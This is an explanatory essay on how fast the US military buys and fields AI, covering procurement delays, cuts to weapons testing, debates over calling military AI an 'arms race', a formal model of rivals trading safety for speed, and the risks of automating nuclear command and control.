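Steckler studied autonomous drones and identified eight obstacles to military AI: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Buying rules fall mainly under bureaucracy but also affect several of the other obstacles. He doesn't estimate how much delay each obstacle causes, but his cases show where faster contracts would help.

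Replicator is the clearest example of delay caused by buying rules. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each. Two officials told Steckler that Replicator had no budget of its own and relied on money from the services, so it had to use their existing contracts. Two offices also shared responsibility for the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and the other for its munition. A single portfolio executive might have fixed that split, but American factories would still have lacked the capacity to build thousands more drones.

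A fast contract produced a usable weapon in the case of LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won the $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. But LUCAS was based on a design already proven in war, while much military AI is still unproven.

Other delays have little to do with contracts:

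- **Data.** In 2024 the manager of the Army's Project Linchpin, which supplies AI tools, said the service's data was scattered and unlabeled. A faster contract gets a developer to that data sooner, but the developer still can't train a good model on it.
- **Testing.** The Navy awarded a contract for the Fire Scout unmanned helicopter in 2012 and flew it a year later. It then needed six more years of development and assessment before clearing the aircraft for operations.
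- **Training and trust.** During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because he or she was unsure about using it in combat. The Navy had already bought the software.
- **Staff.** The Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, including people who knew how to run the purchases that it now wants to speed up.

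Nolan Sweeney, an Air Force officer, also focuses mainly on staffing in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (2025). He wants the service to put AI engineers in ordinary units, where they can see which tasks waste time and build tools with the people who do those tasks. He also wants one general to lead AI adoption for six to ten years, because past military innovations usually took at least a decade to overcome resistance. Roper had less than three years, and many of his projects were still at the demonstration stage when he left. Their progress then depended on successors with other priorities.

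Maven is the best evidence that the military can overcome these obstacles. The current version, built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. Steckler reports that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said image recognition had raised the number of targets the system could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Maven is usable military AI on a large scale, but it took nine years of work on data, software and users' habits. Steckler adds that faster targeting did not bring strategic success in Iran.

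### Quality and price

Critics worry that the Pentagon is speeding up by removing useful checks. Steckler supports many of the reforms but warns that officials under pressure to move fast may skip steps such as examining a product's technical data before buying it. He also thinks abolishing the old requirements process could leave companies unsure what to build. A portfolio executive's office must now handle contracts, airworthiness and cybersecurity together, which may be too much for one team.

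The largest cut has been to testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon reduced the staff of DOT&E, its operational testing office, by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent. Hegseth said some of the office's work was redundant, but two former directors warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". This had already happened with the Switchblade drone, which performed poorly in Ukraine after early testing that did not prepare it for Russian jamming.

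Speed can weaken checks on price too. The Air Force decided to buy more tankers from Boeing without a competition, partly to avoid delay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why the Air Force Opted to Skip a Tanker Competition*. The Air Force believes it can still get a "fair and reasonable" price, but it will have no rival bid to compare with Boeing's.

Supporters of faster buying can reply that the old checks did not guarantee quality or a good price either. The F-35 has had a single joint program office since 2001, yet it has run more than a decade late and its costs have grown by $250 billion. Competition can also be quick. In the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, officials scored rival drones on criteria that included ease of use and speed of production, and a Ukrainian design beat the American entries by more than ten points out of 100.

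Ukraine offers the strongest case for lighter testing. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler. For a country fighting for survival, waiting a long time for a better drone can lead to more deaths than fielding a few that fail.

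Field testing works for the drones because they are cheap and a human pilot usually controls them. Users can see when one has missed and throw the rest away. But users may not notice for weeks that an AI targeting program has been confusing two kinds of vehicle, and by then commanders may have acted on thousands of its suggestions. Steckler therefore wants users to test cheap, simple systems in the field, and specialists to test complex ones by attacking their sensors and training data as an enemy would. That would require more testers, and the Pentagon has just cut most of the staff of the office best placed to employ them.

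## Whether treating military AI as a race is accurate or safe

Roper was still in office on December 18, 2020, when a reporter from the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, questioned him at the Defense Writers Group. The reporter asked whether competition with China and Russia might push the United States to field AI too early, especially in lethal weapons. Roper answered that American ethics were a reason to work harder and sooner. He expected rivals to let machines make decisions that the United States would keep for people, so American AI would have to be further ahead to compensate. He feared that the country would misjudge how fast it had to work to keep both its moral standards and the ability to win, not that it would lose those standards.

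Roper's answer deals with the ethics but not really with the timing. A military can intend to keep people in charge and still give them a targeting program that mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers. His answer assumes that the military can adopt AI quickly and still test it adequately. That is possible if the time saved comes from contracts, paperwork and waiting for signatures, which is where he meant to save it, but not if fear of China leads officials to shorten the tests as well.

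Most critics of the "AI race" write about competition in general and never mention Roper, but two of those discussed here, Paul Scharre and Michael Klare, name him.

### What counts as an arms race

In an arms race, rivals build up military capability in response to each other. Scholars often add that the buildup must be unusually fast. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Wallace required the military spending of two or more roughly comparable countries to grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, compared with more than 10 percent, and as much as 25 percent, in an arms race.

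Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2019 that countries' competition to research and adopt AI in every part of their economies "is not really an arms race" (quoted in Mecklin, 2019, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*). She thought that describing the competition in military terms could lead governments to adopt policies that make an actual war more likely.

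Scharre, citing Roff, adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. He expects civilian uses to matter more than weapons in the long term, because higher productivity compounds and eventually pays for military power. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but rose only 7 percent in Russia.

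This is a good reason not to call all AI competition an arms race, but it applies less to Roper's narrower subject, military adoption. Armies put combustion engines into tanks, and a country that was slow to do so was at a military disadvantage even if it used engines widely in farming.

Scharre's second argument is about spending. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest an "adoption competition". On a narrower count, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That increase is about 31 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, well above Wallace's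 threshold. But Wallace was measuring whole military budgets, and one small item can grow that fast with little effect on the total.

Scharre is right that military AI was not an arms race in Wallace's sense, but spending is a poor measure of competition in software because copies cost so little. Two air forces could respond to each other's every update for years and barely change their budgets. Roper wrote of a "digital arms race with China" in a 2020 article for Wired, but his argument requires only that the slower adopter be at a disadvantage.

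Calling military AI a race can mislead people about how far ahead the other side is. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, Haydn Belfield and a co-author warn that nuclear history contains many overblown fears about an opponent's lead. The best-known example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it had only a handful.

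### Why both sides could end up less safe

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose the United States introduces software that can pick a target and recommend a strike within seconds. China might worry that its missile launchers would not survive the first minutes of a war, and let its own software order them to move or fire. American commanders would then have less time to decide, and a reason to automate more.

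Scharre thinks competition over military AI could lead to fighting too fast for people to control or stop. Bob Work, who approved Project Maven, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if rivals' fully automated weapons made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Stock markets have had a similar problem with high-speed trading programs, which can set off a "flash crash", and regulators respond by halting trading automatically. No regulator can halt a war between two countries, so the countries would have to agree on a way to stop the fighting themselves.

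As Scharre notes, the political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that arming is sometimes the better choice in this dilemma, even when a rival will respond. The choice depends partly on whether the advantage lasts, and any single advantage might be short-lived in the endless contest of fixes and countermeasures that Roper called algorithmic warfare.

Competition could also make AI less safe before it reaches the battlefield. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of both having a race and talking about one. Either can make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. If American officials believe China is about to field an AI weapon, they may approve their own sooner, even if the Chinese weapon is years away.

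Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of such a race could help start one. Arbel and Tokson point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". President Trump had already canceled an order that made AI companies report basic safety information. These examples concern commercial AI, so they show that race talk has accompanied looser rules, but not that it has changed how the military tests weapons.

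Scharre's view of the danger is nearly the reverse of Roper's. In a 2019 essay, excerpted by CNAS (2019), the Washington research institute where he works, he wrote that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than the perception of a race, which would make everyone rush out unsafe systems. Two years later he criticized Roper by name for a line in the Wired article: "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." He acknowledged that Roper had also called for using AI safely and effectively, but thought the overriding message was to go faster. Scharre does not want the United States to stay out of the competition, but he wants it to test more and to stop sending messages that encourage other countries to test less.

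His best example of cutting corners is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. But according to the program's manager, the pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case shows the danger of skipping tests, but also that a military may skip them without a race.

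Slow programs can also be run carelessly. The F-35 went into production before its first test flight, even though the program took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment. This supports Roper's argument, because it suggests that much of the delay in the old system did not improve safety. It also means that a faster system must protect testing separately, because removing paperwork will not do so.

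In Roper's time, it was unclear what adequate testing of AI would involve. In a 2019 study ordered by Congress, RAND researchers found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe and worked properly. Another danger is that officials carry out every test but accept worse results. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race weakens long-established safety thresholds, which would rule out many AI systems as too unreliable for critical uses.

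### A model of trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how much safety competitors might give up when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a matter of luck, but the team chooses its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, its AI has a 90 percent chance of working and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster.

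The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds a rival's success. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 that do not know how capable either of them is, and let capability vary between 0 and 1. The results for Team A are:

| Team A's safety | Team B's safety | A finishes first | A builds a working AI |
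|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 23.8% |

When both teams are completely safe, Team A benefits from lowering its safety level to 0.9, because the better chance of finishing first outweighs the new risk of disaster. Team B then has a reason to cut its own safety. Both teams stop at 0.5, where the added risk from a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. Neither team is more likely to win than at the start, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 percent.

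For teams in this position, the equilibrium level of safety is the range of capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Here it is 1 ÷ (1 × 2), or 0.5. With five teams it would be 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. With two teams and an enmity of only 0.5, the formula gives 1, so neither team cuts safety.

In the first example, the chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds if both teams know exactly how capable each of them is, because a leader with a rival close behind takes large risks to stay ahead. This result does not count against Scharre's proposal that countries tell each other how they test AI, because the added risk in the model comes from information about capability, not about precautions.

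The model assumes that there is one prize, that only the first team gets it, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Those assumptions suit a race to build a single overwhelmingly powerful AI, but they mostly don't fit military purchasing. The Air Force buys many separate programs, and if China is first with better radar software, the Air Force can still field its own a year later. When a program fails, the first people harmed are often the crew using it, so the buyer has a strong reason to test. Testing can also make a weapon more effective, whereas in the model safety only slows a team down.

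The part about enmity applies better. Officials who think a Chinese lead would be as bad as a catastrophe will accept more risk to prevent that lead. Roper's fear that a late starter might never catch up would have this effect, because it makes many small contests seem more like one contest for a single prize. Writing about AI in general, Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that competitors may be going as fast as they can, but it does not follow that speed is good for them, "even selfishly".

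*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, which is closer to military purchasing. It quotes an earlier study by Geist and Lohn, who expected the danger to be greatest just after AI makes something new possible, while errors and misunderstandings are still common. States under intense competition have a reason to deploy during that period.

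### Automated command and nuclear weapons

The most serious version of the safety objection concerns the networks that Roper was building. In *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, Klare (2020), a defense scholar connected with the Arms Control Association, examined the Pentagon's plan to modernize nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn the president of an attack and carry an order to launch. Klare saw that automation appealed to planners because they might have little time to respond. A long-range missile gives up to 30 minutes' warning, but some of the new hypersonic missiles could arrive in five, and it might be impossible to tell whether they carry nuclear warheads.

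The Pentagon was meanwhile developing a network to connect all its conventional forces, with the Air Force's ABMS as its planned core. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said this network and the nuclear one were "intertwined", although some nuclear parts would have to stay separate. Klare concluded that reports from a conventional battle would flow automatically into the nuclear system and could make an enemy's next move look more threatening than it was.

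He described two ways this could go wrong. The first is automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a computer warning of an American missile attack and correctly reported it as a false alarm. A president with five minutes to decide and a confident recommendation from a computer might not hesitate as Petrov did. The second is that engineers have no records of a real nuclear war from which a program could learn to tell a true warning from a false one.

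The other risk is a "flash war", in which each side's software treats the other's precautions as preparations to attack. One side puts its missiles on alert, the other side's software recommends doing the same, and the first side's software takes this as confirmation that the other side is preparing to attack.

Klare (2023), in *The Future of AI Is War*, quoted Roper's description of ABMS as a tool that would exchange data between machines and offer commanders options, including "early engagement". He also quoted Roper's joke that he would love to name it Skynet, after the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Klare expected the system to eventually send firing instructions straight to weapons and largely bypass people. The joke is not evidence of that, and Roper repeatedly said he wanted people involved because AI was easy to fool, though his intentions would not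 bind whoever ran the network after him.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says any government is unlikely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. China, for instance, reserves that authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. But the article argues that AI still makes nuclear war more likely by encouraging arms racing and miscalculation. Klare's warnings about bad advice and hurried leaders are therefore more convincing than his picture of "robot generals" using nuclear weapons on their own.

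### What caution costs

Supporters of faster adoption reply that caution can also lead to defeat. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, published a story in which a Chinese force with better AI destroys an American division. The story attributes the defeat to the "Skynet effect", in which fear of killer computers has discouraged the US military from using AI. This fictional example illustrates how delay could do harm, but not how much. Ukraine's experience with drones is much better evidence, but only for a country already at war. In peacetime, the harm from delay depends on whether a war starts before testing ends, which nobody knows.

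Roper's best reply was that limited use reveals faults that study would miss. In a test that same month, a communications relay on a Valkyrie drone stopped working, apparently because a connector came loose during the rocket-assisted takeoff. He told the Defense Writers Group that such failures were the reason to test. He was considering entering ARTUµ in a hacking contest so that outsiders could look for ways to beat it. He also liked that the U-2's unit listed ARTUµ as a pilot on the flight records, because people do not expect a pilot to be infallible.

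Like Roper, Scharre wants militaries to experiment and build prototypes. They disagree about what should happen before regular use. Scharre insists on rigorous tests in realistic conditions, while Roper was less consistent. He accepted full certification for hardware, but he also said that it made no sense to study things in the era of AI and that it was better to let the AI start "doing and learning".

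As with Ukraine's cheap drones, that is reasonable for Skyborg, an Air Force project to put AI in drones cheap enough to lose. Roper expected an enemy to fool some of them and did not think it would matter much, but it would matter a great deal if the AI were choosing targets near a nuclear base. He also wanted every aircraft's AI to learn at once from what any one of them discovered, as he said Tesla's cars do with potholes. Sharing lessons this way would spread mistakes as quickly as corrections.

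### Whether China would match American restraint

Another reply is that American restraint would give China an advantage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, "The adversary has no rules on this," though he was talking mainly about cyberwarfare.

China has accepted at least one limit on military AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither leader had much reason to give that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by agreeing. The agreement did not cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response, and it included no means of verification. It is therefore weak evidence that China would accept a limit that slowed its conventional forces. Such a limit would also be hard to check, because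 satellite photographs of a drone cannot show whether its software waits for a person's approval.

The principle had gained wide support by September 2026, but governments had done little to put it into practice. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wrote that there were still no agreed definitions, rules or ways of holding anyone to account. Nuclear-armed states had not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle. Kimball said the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired that February. He urged Trump and Xi to start talks at their Washington summit later in the month. His proposals included automated "firebreaks" to stop AI from taking steps toward nuclear escalation, and regular reports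 on how each military uses AI in nuclear operations.

The United States does not need China's agreement to test its own weapons. If an American targeting program fails in combat, China benefits even if its own programs are no better. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt and Bob Work led, expected China and Russia to field AI after less rigorous testing. Scharre notes that the commission wanted the United States to adopt AI faster but still recommended that the Pentagon test it more thoroughly.
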